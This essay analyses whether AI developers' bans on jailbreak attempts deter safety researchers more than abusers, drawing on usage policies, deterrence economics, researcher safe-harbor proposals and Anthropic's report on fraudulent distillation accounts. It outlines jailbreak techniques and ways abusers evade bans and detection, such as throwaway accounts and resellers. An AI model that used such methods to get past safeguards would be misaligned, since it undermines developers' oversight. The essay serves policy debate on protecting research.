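# The asymmetric deterrence argument against banning jailbreak attempts

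## What the bans say, and the argument against them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to write answers to whatever people type. The companies that run such models, among them OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware or a nerve agent recipe. They also filter what users send and what the model returns, and monitor accounts for patterns of misuse. These refusals, filters and monitoring are the model's safeguards. A jailbreak attempt is an input meant to make the model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

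Jailbreak methods range from crude to laborious. A user may ask for a play in which a chemist explains a synthesis line by line. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists, among other methods, requests in languages for which little training text exists and prompts that use persuasion. A failed attempt still counts as an attempt because the definition depends on what the user was trying to do.

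A good-faith researcher and a determined abuser may type the same prompt. The researcher tests safeguards to find and report flaws, and takes care to avoid harm. The abuser wants the harmful output and will spend effort to get it. The developer sees the text and some facts about the account, and often cannot tell from these which of the two is typing.

Developers forbid jailbreak attempts in their terms and suspend or close the accounts of people who make them. Critics object that the bans stop researchers, who have much to lose, but hardly deter abusers, who open new accounts or move to models that no company supervises. This effect is called asymmetric deterrence, in which a rule discourages harmless or useful conduct more than the harmful conduct it is aimed at. Defenders reply that the bans make abuse harder, limit how much abusers can do, and help developers identify them.

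### The clauses in force

OpenAI's current rules, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026. They prohibit using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards", which are listed a few lines below terrorism and weapons development. Both phrases were already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). The ban on unsolicited safety testing is the broader of the two, because a researcher who sends a model five hundred plainly worded harmful questions and counts the refusals has not circumvented any safeguards, but has arguably done unsolicited safety testing.

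The 2026 text adds a sentence allowing users to employ OpenAI's models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking", but a cautious lawyer would not read it as repealing the ban on unsolicited testing. The sentence appears in a passage about training rival models on OpenAI's outputs, and OpenAI limits it to uses "within these boundaries". OpenAI also grants exceptions to "specific partners" case by case, sometimes with written terms, and each exception covers only the partner, use and conditions OpenAI has approved.

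Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" in its products "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its examples include jailbreaking and prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to a model, often inside a document or web page that it reads. The policy also forbids using a different account to get around a ban. The latest revision took effect on November 12, 2026, according to Business Today.

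Anthropic's rules exempt some research, but anyone who wants to test Claude's own safeguards still has to ask first, as the jailbreak clause requires. Business Today reported that the new rules exclude "testing and research", but that exclusion belongs to a rule against sustained, needless cruelty towards the company's models. A separate exemption for security research, under the heading on breaking into computer systems, covers only systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's permission to test, and Anthropic owns Claude.

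The social network X and the company behind its chatbot, Grok, have the bluntest wording. In December 2025 PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that X's terms of January 15, 2026 would prohibit jailbreaking, "prompt engineering" and prompt injection when users intend to override safety controls, and that X could close violators' accounts. X's notice, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), described the change only as "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". Another clause, quoted in *You are prohibited from attempting to gain unauthorized access* (Dr_Jeff, 2026) on a site that annotates terms of service, forbids users to "probe, scan, or test the vulnerability of any system or network". X revised its terms again, effective October 9, 2026. The summary in *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) covers courts, class actions and responsibility for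 content, and mentions no change to the rule on jailbreaks.

SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok and has been in force since August 14, prohibits "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". It later bars users from circumventing safeguards unless they belong to an "official Red Team" or have "our official written consent". A red team is a group that attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weak points. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing". The change is small, but it is consistent with the other companies' policies, which let researchers test if the developer has agreed beforehand. None of these companies gives standing permission in its general rules.

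### Prohibition, detection and account ban

People on both sides of the dispute use "the ban" as a single name for three bans that serve different purposes.

The prohibition is a contract clause, such as the ones above. It restrains people who read it and either care about keeping their word or fear what the other party might do about a breach.

Detection is how the developer notices an attempt. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and suspect), lists of blocked terms, user reports, and human reviewers who check what the software picks out. A flag is an automatic mark that a request may break the rules, and it need not lead to punishment. Anthropic, for example, tells users that hitting one of its real-time blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation".

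An account ban, meaning suspension or closure, is the most severe of several measures. OpenAI may instead send a warning or limit access. It says it considers how severe the violation is and whether the user has done it before, and users may appeal. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling, limits, suspension and termination, and may use any of them even when it only suspects a breach.

If a developer dropped the prohibition and kept the other two, detection would continue as before, because a classifier works on text and doesn't depend on the contract. The developer could also still ban most determined abusers under other rules. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write ransomware also breaks the rule against malware, and someone seeking a nerve agent breaks the rule against weapons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the company revoking access when it detects a user trying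 to plan violence, which the rule about violence alone would allow. The jailbreak clause is therefore nearly redundant against abusers with an obviously harmful purpose.

Without the ban, the developer could no longer punish a user for the attempt alone when the output broke no other rule or the user's purpose remained unclear. At present it need only show that a user tried to get past the safeguards, and can act without working out why. It would lose that advantage. It would also lose one ground for a lawsuit, since Longpre and colleagues note that breaching a usage policy breaches the terms of service, which a company can enforce in court. And the ban would no longer deter people who follow rules because they are rules, or people whose university's lawyers require them to comply.

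Repealing the prohibition would be of limited help to researchers, because other rules would still apply. A researcher can only show that a model will write malware by making it write malware, and the rule against creating malware has no exception for demonstrating that safeguards fail. The classifier would still flag the request, and a reviewer might still close the account. Objections to the prohibition are therefore mostly about legal risk and conscientious people's reluctance to break a written rule, while objections to account bans are about losing access. A company could address either without addressing the other, so proposals for a safe harbor, a promise to leave alone researchers who follow agreed rules, usually include both a promise not to sue and a promise not to ban.

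### The argument and the replies

Longpre and colleagues put a mild form of the case in one sentence, which concedes that the terms deter malicious behavior before objecting that they restrict good-faith research as well. With its steps separated, the stronger version that critics now press runs like this:

1. The prohibition and the threat of an account ban deter many good-faith researchers, whose attempts would have found flaws that developers could then fix.
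2. They deter few determined abusers, because an abuser works from throwaway accounts, opened or bought for use until the developer closes them, and then replaces them.
3. Abusers whom a ban does stop can switch to an open model, one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained program) anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.
4. Therefore the ban costs more safety than it buys.

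The first three steps are factual claims, but the fourth follows from them only if the lost research is worth more than the prevented abuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban stops 90 of 100 researchers and only 5 of 100 abusers. If each stopped researcher would have added one unit of safety and each stopped abuser would have done 30 units of harm, the ban loses 90 units and saves 150, so it is worth having. If each abuser would have done only 10 units of harm, the ban saves 50 and is not worth having. The critic therefore has to show more than that researchers give up at a higher rate than abusers. The critic also has to compare the value of the lost research with that of the prevented abuse, which is much harder to measure than the number of closed accounts.

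Defenders of the bans reply that a replacement account takes money, a payment method, time, and perhaps a phone number, so some would-be abusers will not bother. They add that even an abuser who always comes back loses working time at each ban, and that interruptions hurt a criminal business that needs a million answers a month far more than a person who needs one. In February 2026, Anthropic reported some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which can be read as evidence that replacement is feasible or as evidence of how much replacement a large operation needs.

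Defenders' last reply is that a developer learns from each attempt it catches, even when the abuser returns the next day under another name. Each attempt can leave abuse signals, which are flags and account records that help the developer identify an abuser. This reply is in tension with the one about cost, because a ban that frightens abusers away produces no signals from them. Still, a ban can drive off casual abusers while professionals stay and produce signals. But the signals come from detection, which would continue if the ban were repealed. Closing an account may even cut the developer off from someone it was watching.

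However, the prohibition itself can make flags a better signal of abuse, and defenders can argue this from the critics' own first two premises. Suppose 900 researchers and 100 abusers each trigger one flag, so one flag in ten comes from an abuser. If a prohibition deters 800 of the researchers and none of the abusers, half of the remaining 200 flags come from abusers, and a human reviewer catches five times as many abusers per hour. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is sound. The more the prohibition deters researchers relative to abusers, the stronger the evidence each flag provides. A critic can answer that developers could separate the two groups by letting researchers register. Verified access, in which users prove their identity and purpose in return for looser safeguards, does roughly that without requiring 800 people to stop testing.

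### Beccaria and the criminologists

The argument is older than computers. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria used laws against carrying weapons as his example of a false idea of utility, meaning a rule that gives up a thousand real benefits to avoid a trifling harm. He wrote that such laws disarm "those only who are not disposed to commit the crime" that the laws are supposed to prevent. Thomas Jefferson copied the passage into his legal notebook, and people have credited it to him ever since, according to Monticello's *Laws that forbid the carrying of arms*.

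Beccaria's familiar point is that a man willing to murder will not obey a rule about pistols. Similarly, someone willing to defraud strangers with a chatbot will not obey Anthropic's rule against opening a second account after a ban. Beccaria also argues, in the passage Jefferson extracted, that disarmed citizens are easier to attack. Likewise, if no honest person looks for a flaw that allows jailbreaks, it stays open, and the first person to find it may not intend to report it.

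Every law restrains law-abiding people more than others, including the law against bank robbery, so this alone is not a reason to oppose a ban. Beccaria's case differs because he also thought law-abiding people did good by going armed. Likewise, the argument about jailbreaks has force only so far as jailbreak attempts by honest people are useful, and some defenders see much of what circulates as jailbreaking as sport, or as a supply of ready-made recipes for the people in the second premise. The comparison with arms is also imperfect because a gunmaker has no control over a pistol after it is sold, while a developer that runs a closed model on its own machines handles each request and can refuse it.

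Economists and criminologists later made the general question testable. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated an offender as someone weighing a gain against the risk of punishment. An offence brings an income *Y*, and with probability *p* the offender is caught and pays a penalty *f*, so the expected utility of the offence is *p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*), where U is how much the person values a given sum. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, so doubling the chance of capture has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought the chance of capture mattered more, and he showed this would imply that offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments in question.

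Later evidence is mostly consistent with the courts' experience. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is far more consistent than the evidence for severity. It adds that nearly all the evidence on certainty concerns the chance that the police catch the offender, and very little concerns the chance that punishment follows. Beccaria had already argued that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that the offender hopes to escape.

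For determined abusers, Nagin's finding is a weak reason for developers to invest in detection and worry less about penalties. Apprehension deters burglars because it leads to an arrest, which identifies them, gives them a record and may send them to jail. An abuser detected using a throwaway account loses only that account. Nagin's finding depends on being caught being a harm in itself, which the second premise of the critics' argument denies.

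### The decision in numbers

Becker's formula, adapted to jailbreaks, gives a simple rule for when a person will make an attempt. Let *b* be the benefit the person expects, *p* the chance that the developer detects the attempt and closes the account, *L* the loss that a ban would inflict, and *c* the effort. The person attempts if

*b* > *pL* + *c*.

Of the three parts of a ban, detection sets *p*, and the account ban, along with any lawsuit, sets *L*. The prohibition affects *L* by making the lawsuit possible. It also raises *c* for conscientious people, who mind knowingly breaking a contract even when no one is looking.

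The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose *p* is 0.2 for everyone. A researcher who loses an account loses $5,000, because the account also supports other projects, perhaps a whole group's. Longpre and colleagues make this point about researchers' access. An abuser loses $20, the price of another throwaway account. The expected losses are $1,000 for the researcher and $4 for the abuser. Suppose also that the effort is worth $100 for each.

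Without a ban, both the researcher and the abuser attempt a jailbreak whenever the benefit exceeds $100. With the ban, the researcher needs a benefit above $1,100 and the abuser needs one above $104. The ban therefore deters researchers whose benefit lies between $100 and $1,100, but only those abusers whose benefit lies between $100 and $104. In this form, the critics' argument requires only that abusers have less to lose than researchers, not that they are braver or cleverer.

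Three factors missing from this calculation widen the gap. First, most of the good from a repaired flaw goes to other people, while the researcher gets only a publication or a small reward and an abuser keeps the proceeds. Second, researchers intend to tell the developer what they found, so for anyone who reports under a real name the chance of detection is nearer 1 than 0.2, and the expected loss nearer $5,000 than $1,000. Third, people with a career to protect tend to dislike gambles, so a one-in-five chance of losing $5,000 weighs on them more heavily than a certain loss of $1,000. Harsher penalties, such as permanent bans or threats of legal action, therefore most deter people who use their real names and have jobs to lose. Better detection does little to correct this, because even if the developer caught every attempt (*p* = 1), the abuser's expected loss per attempt would rise only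 from $4 to $20.

The comparison changes when an abuser needs more than one attempt. Suppose each attempt carries the same 0.2 chance of a ban. The researcher has only one account to lose, so the expected loss rises towards $5,000 but never exceeds it. The abuser has to pay for a new account after every ban, so the expected cost keeps rising with the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Researcher's expected loss | Abuser's expected loss |
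|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $4 |
| 10 | $4,463 | $40 |
| 100 | about $5,000 | $400 |
| 1,250 | about $5,000 | $5,000 |

At 1,250 attempts the abuser has gone through about 250 accounts and paid as much as the researcher. This supports the defenders' argument about scale, within limits. For a fraud ring that wants a steady stream of output, bans are a running cost to weigh against revenue. Someone who wants one dangerous answer and can get it in ten tries pays $40. Bans therefore discourage high-volume abuse but offer almost no protection when a single successful answer is enough to cause the harm.

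Blocking the output can deter abusers without any increase in the penalty. If the safeguards block the answer with probability *q*, the abuser attempts only if (1 − *q*)*b* > *pL* + *c*. An abuser with $150 to gain goes ahead when *q* is zero, because $150 exceeds $104. If the safeguards block nine attempts in ten, the expected gain falls to $15 and the abuser gives up. Researchers lose much less, because evidence that a safeguard held is also a finding. Blocking therefore deters abusers more than researchers, while account bans do the reverse. This gives a developer choosing between spending on filters and spending on bans a reason to prefer better filters, though filters that block too much will also frustrate many ordinary users.

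### What the abuser could do instead

The rule so far assumes that the alternative to attempting a jailbreak is doing nothing. But abusers can usually turn to another provider or an open model, and this movement in response to a ban is called displacement. Sometimes it begins before any account closes. On the day PiunikaWeb reported X's new clause, Reddit had shut a forum of more than 229,000 members who traded jailbreaks, and PiunikaWeb described them filling up servers on Discord, a chat service, within hours. The sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023, had started from an open model, so there was no account to close.

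Let *b*₀ be what an abuser can get from the best open model, after the cost of running it. The most that a closed model adds is then *b* − *b*₀, and the rule becomes

*b* − *b*₀ > *pL* + *c*.

An abuser who would gain $500 from the closed model and $400 from the open one gains only $100 more by jailbreaking the closed model. That is less than the earlier $100 of effort plus the $4 expected loss, so the abuser uses the open model instead. This looks like a success in the developer's records, because the jailbreak attempts have stopped, but the abuser still gains $400. Good open models make abusers easier to deter but also make deterring them less useful, because abusers lose little by switching. A fall in jailbreak attempts after a ban is therefore weak evidence that harm has fallen, unless someone has also looked at what the abusers did next.

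Researchers have no comparable substitute for testing deployed systems. Many test open models, but a flaw in an open model is not a flaw in the safeguards around ChatGPT or Claude. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers prefer to test deployed systems with millions of users, where the risk is immediate. When a ban stops such a test, all of its value is lost.

This can reverse the earlier result. In the example with 90 deterred researchers and 5 deterred abusers, each act of abuse did 30 units of harm, so the ban prevented 150 units of harm and lost 90 units of research benefit. If each of those five abusers can still do 20 units of harm with an open model, the ban prevents only 10 units per abuser, or 50 in all, which is less than the 90 lost. In this example, the ban is worthwhile only if each abuser would do over 18 units less harm with the open model than with the closed one.

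## The 2024 proposal for a researcher safe harbor

On March 5, 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors, most of them at American universities, published the best-known statement of the researchers' complaint. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. An open letter with the same request came out with the paper, and hundreds of people had signed it by the time they announced it.

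The asymmetry argument appears in only one sentence of the paper, in a section about account bans. Longpre and colleagues write that without technical protection for researchers, a "mismatch" can develop between malicious and non-malicious actors, because "the latter are discouraged from investigating vulnerabilities exploited by the former". Eight of them used "asymmetry" instead of "mismatch" in a blog post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

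This claim is narrower than the four-step argument that critics now make. It covers the first step, that researchers hold back, and assumes that some abusers carry on. The authors don't claim that throwaway accounts are cheap, or that banned abusers lose nothing by switching to open models. They believe the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, but admit in an appendix that others may disagree and that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

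### Evidence that researchers hold back

The evidence comes mostly from informal discussions among the paper's authors and colleagues who test AI systems. The paper reports that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who test a system, and then do only what those people got away with. One suspension can therefore deter people whose own accounts were never at risk. Other researchers choose safer topics, such as mild prompts instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images. A count of published papers would not show this loss, although the missing work is on the worst risks. Still others finish a study but share it only with close contacts.

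The authors call these discussions "an imperfect sample". The sample consists of people who chose to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up for fear of a lawsuit. Those are the people the argument is about, and their absence makes the deterrence look smaller than it was. On the other hand, people who write a paper asking for protection have probably had, or heard of, more trouble than most, which would make the deterrence look larger. Nobody can tell which bias is larger. The discussions are good evidence that some researchers held back, but they don't show what proportion did, so they can't support a figure like the 90 researchers in 100 in the earlier example.

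The paper also contains evidence that many researchers went ahead anyway. As examples of useful outside testing, it lists studies that got past safeguards with persuasion, automated searches for jailbreaks, and the companies' own customisation services, which let researchers train the safety behaviour out of a model. The companies' terms forbade much of this work, but the researchers published it under their own names. OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax", yet many researchers were still hesitant to test its models, which suggests that uncertainty deterred them more than the number of bans did.

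The authors knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (which made the chatbot Pi) and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were, what the researchers had typed, or whether they got their accounts back.

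"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes one case in detail, that of an artist who found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, explanation or refund, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars. The paper cites an article by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, and Southen is also one of the paper's 23 authors. That doesn't make the story wrong, but the only detailed case comes from within the group asking for protection. The case is also only loosely relevant to the argument about jailbreaks, because the artist was testing for copied images and Midjourney had its own money at stake. Its terms warned users whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

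The same passage weakens the critics' second premise, that abusers can easily open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues write that creating new accounts is "not trivial" because of blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses. An abuser would meet the same obstacle. If a replacement account costs the abuser $100, counting the lost subscription and a fresh card, rather than the $20 in the earlier example, the abuser's expected loss per attempt rises from $4 to $20. The abuser has then lost as much as the researcher after 250 attempts instead of 1,250. A critic can fairly reply that the artist was presumably paying with a personal card, while a criminal may use someone else's. But the premise then depends on a supply of stolen or disposable payment details, and an amateur with one card may well find a ban hard to get around.

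Two years later the evidence is only slightly better, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much AI safety research the bans deter. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of prompts for testing models. The study examined how practitioners build and judge these collections and what support they need, not whether bans deter research. The interviewers invited 76 people, whom they found by searching for public datasets and papers, so the sample included only people who had already done the research and not those who had given up. A study that recruited this way could not show how common deterrence is, even if it asked about bans.

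The closest thing to a measurement of deterrence covers computer security in general. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 112 people online from December 20, 2025 to January 18, 2026. Of these, 90 called themselves security researchers and 22 journalists. About 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work, including some who had never received one. But among those who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change anything.

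These figures are compatible because retraction applies to finished work, while fear can stop a project before it starts. The asymmetry argument is mainly about projects that never start, so the 44% is the more relevant figure, but it is rough. It combines fear of criminals with fear of companies' lawyers, and it covers responses ranging from publishing under an employer's name to dropping a subject. Doe and Whittaker recruited respondents through their own sites and social media, and they warn that the sample is not random. Of the respondents, 62% had been in the field for at least seven years, so the survey mostly reached people who had stayed. In some cases an employer decided to retract the work, which supports the earlier point that institutions can be more cautious than their employees.

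The one report of researchers stopping in large numbers comes from a neighbouring field. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 article in the technology news site Ars Technica, in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them. Fear of being sued can therefore stop research on a platform, but those researchers were studying a social network, and an account ban is a different threat from a lawsuit.

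### The two promises

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises because researchers face two kinds of risk. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for disclosing flaws. It waives the terms that would forbid the research and treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It also gives up claims under the part of US copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. Researchers separately sought an exemption from that part of the law, but the government refused it. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will say publicly that the work was in good faith.

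Under the technical safe harbor, which concerns accounts, the company promises only to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith researchers. This is weaker than a flat promise not to sue. The company also promises to provide a fair appeals process and restore any account it closed by mistake. In return, researchers test only systems the rules cover, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days.

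The earlier rule for when a person attempts a jailbreak put both kinds of loss into a single *L*. Separating them shows what each promise is worth. Let *A* be the cost of losing an account and *p* the chance of a ban, as before. Let *S* be the cost of a lawsuit and *r* the chance of one. The researcher goes ahead if

*b* > *pA* + *rS* + *c*.

This example keeps the earlier figures of $100 of effort and a 0.2 chance of losing an account worth $5,000. It adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a lawsuit that would cost $200,000, or $200 on average. It also assumes that an appeals process restores four out of five wrongly closed accounts, and that a researcher whose account is restored loses $500 of work while waiting. The average cost of a ban then falls from $5,000 to $1,400. All figures are illustrative.

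| Protection | Benefit the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| None | $1,300 |
| Legal safe harbor only | $1,100 |
| Technical safe harbor only, through appeals | $580 |
| Both, through appeals | $380 |
| Both, with no mistaken bans | $100 |

On these numbers, the technical safe harbor accounts for most of the reduction in a researcher's expected loss, because a ban is much more likely than a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* names no AI company that had sued a safety researcher. Its nearest example is OpenAI's attempt to have part of the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit dismissed by arguing that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT. But the average understates the legal safe harbor's value to people who would be ruined by a $200,000 loss, and to a university whose lawyers will not approve a project that breaks a contract.

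The legal safe harbor covers only civil lawsuits by the company, and some tests are crimes whatever the company promises. For example, asking an image generator for certain kinds of pictures can itself be illegal. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments address such cases through statutes or published prosecution policies, like the one the US Department of Justice issued for security research in 2022.

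Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for conventional security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who published findings that embarrassed the company would therefore depend on that company's judgment for protection. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" calls removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

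### Judging researchers by what they did

Any proposal to protect people who attempt jailbreaks has to explain why abusers wouldn't claim the protection too. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" borrows its answer from a 2022 proposal about research on social media. Protection depends on whether a check afterwards finds that the person followed the rules, not on whether they are a researcher. The paper argues that this would not help abusers, because they will have broken the rules.

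This answer is sound for lawsuits. A company can wait months before suing, and by then it can check whether the person reported the flaw and whether anyone was hurt. An abuser who used the output to defraud people fails that test and can be sued as before. An abuser might also take the harmful output and then report the flaw, but would gain little, because fraud remains a crime and a lawsuit from the developer was probably never the main worry.

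An account ban, by contrast, is meant to prevent whatever the user might do next, so the developer has to decide soon after the account is flagged. At that point a researcher and an abuser may have typed the same jailbreak. The acts that would distinguish them, reporting to the company or selling the output, may not happen for days or weeks.

A slow review does harm whether flagged accounts stay open or are closed. Suppose, as before, that 900 researchers and 100 abusers each trigger a flag, and that a review takes 30 days, the period Longpre and colleagues suggest for appeals. If the developer leaves all the accounts open during the review, the abusers gain up to 3,000 days of access in total. If it closes them all and later restores the researchers' accounts, the researchers lose up to 27,000 days. Which is worse depends on how much harm an abuser can do in a month. A fraud ring might do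 a lot, while someone seeking a single recipe has probably done the damage before any review starts.

The authors partly concede the point. They write that an exemption from enforcement "may need to be reviewed in advance", or at least when a company suspends someone unfairly. Their appendix sketches a system that does both:

1. Before starting, researchers register their names, their institution, the API key they will use (the code that identifies their requests), a timetable, and the forbidden topics they mean to test.
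2. When the company's system flags an account, the company looks for a matching registration. If there is none, it may suspend the account.
3. If there is one, the company checks whether the institution is a recognized one, whether the flagged requests fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If it still has doubts, it may suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

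The authors expect the appeals process to rule out "the vast majority" of abusers, which seems plausible because an abuser would need an institution willing to vouch for the work. A more ambitious version of the proposal would let universities and nonprofits authorize their own researchers and make each institution responsible for any misuse under its API keys. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role between Meta and researchers who study Facebook data.

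The claim that abusers gain nothing can hold for account bans only if researchers register in advance instead of having their conduct judged afterward. Abusers would go on using unregistered accounts, as they do now. Registration would disadvantage researchers without an institution, and the artist in the Midjourney case, the proposal's leading example, might well have failed the third step. Registration is also a form of asking permission, which the companies' terms already allow, but someone outside the company would help decide who gets it, and the company would have to explain any refusal.

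### Adoption since 2024

In late January 2024, OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by widening its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The paper described this as the closest thing to a full legal safe harbor at any major company, though it was unclear exactly which activities were covered. The paper also reported that an email asking OpenAI how its usage policy treated research received no reply. By 2025 that policy prohibited "unsolicited safety testing", so it is unclear how much the wider safe harbor protects someone who tests without being asked. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed deliberate stress testing if users immediately reported any forbidden output, but it made no explicit promise not to sue.

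OpenAI's change was also a chance to measure deterrence. Most of its rivals did not widen their protections at the same time, so a researcher could have compared the number of jailbreak studies on each company's models before and after January 2024. Nobody seems to have done this. The comparison would have been imperfect, because researchers also choose models for their popularity or ease of use, but it would have tested whether a promise not to sue leads to research that would not otherwise happen.

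The campaign continued but achieved little at first. In June 2024 Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) appealed to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complaining that companies were "implicitly threatening to ban" people who exposed safety flaws. In February 2025 *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that developers had targeted some AI researchers over their work, and that some had been told to redact parts of their findings.

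Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of flaws. They found that 36% had no channel for such reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Among companies that addressed AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. A researcher who reports a jailbreak is therefore often reporting something the company has said it does not accept, and a safe harbor limited to accepted reports would not help.

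The most concrete result so far came on January 20, 2026, when HackerOne (2026), which runs programs for reporting security flaws to companies, launched a safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to sue over good-faith testing, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim. HackerOne says it followed recommendations including those in the memo by Klyman and colleagues and in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper about how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI.

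HackerOne's version bars a company from deciding alone that a researcher acted in bad faith and from withdrawing the protection retroactively. If the two sides cannot agree, they are to refer to established practice in security research.

It also has gaps. The text contains no promise about accounts, so it lowers a researcher's figure in the table only from $1,300 to $1,100. Companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default for new programs. Adoption doesn't change which systems outsiders may test, so a company could display the badge and leave its chatbot off the list. It covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a bank that builds an assistant on Claude could authorize tests of the assistant, but not of Claude.

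HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. Its announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but that does not necessarily mean Anthropic adopted the AI safe harbor. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside testing, and neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment. OpenAI chose members of its red-team network from applicants and commissioned their work, which for some came to as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, welcomed good-faith reports of security vulnerabilities but, according to CyberScoop, limited researchers to the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. That rule works for a leaking database but suits jailbreaks badly, because a single success may be luck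 and a researcher needs many attempts to show that a method works reliably.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made a different commitment, to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Embedded evaluators have little reason to fear an account ban, but they need the company's permission to get in. The commitment gives no added protection to a graduate student who finds a jailbreak without asking first.

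## 24,000 fraudulent accounts: what Anthropic reported in February 2026

Critics of jailbreak bans say that a banned abuser opens another account. One of the few cases with published numbers involves companies accused of copying Claude through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from distilling Claude.

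In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, which hold accounts in countries where Claude is sold and pass on their customers' requests. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic conceded the critics' point about replacement almost word for word, writing, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place."

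The companies allegedly evaded rules on access from China and on copying, not rules on jailbreaks. In a typical prompt, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which no filter for dangerous content would stop. Repetition revealed the campaigns, as variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic says it identified each of the three companies "with high confidence" from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Its post gives totals and descriptions, but no logs that an outsider could check. Anthropic also used the post to promote a policy, US export controls on advanced chips. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, *Fortune*, 2026) describes a skeptical reception, partly because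 Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded for training. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three companies.

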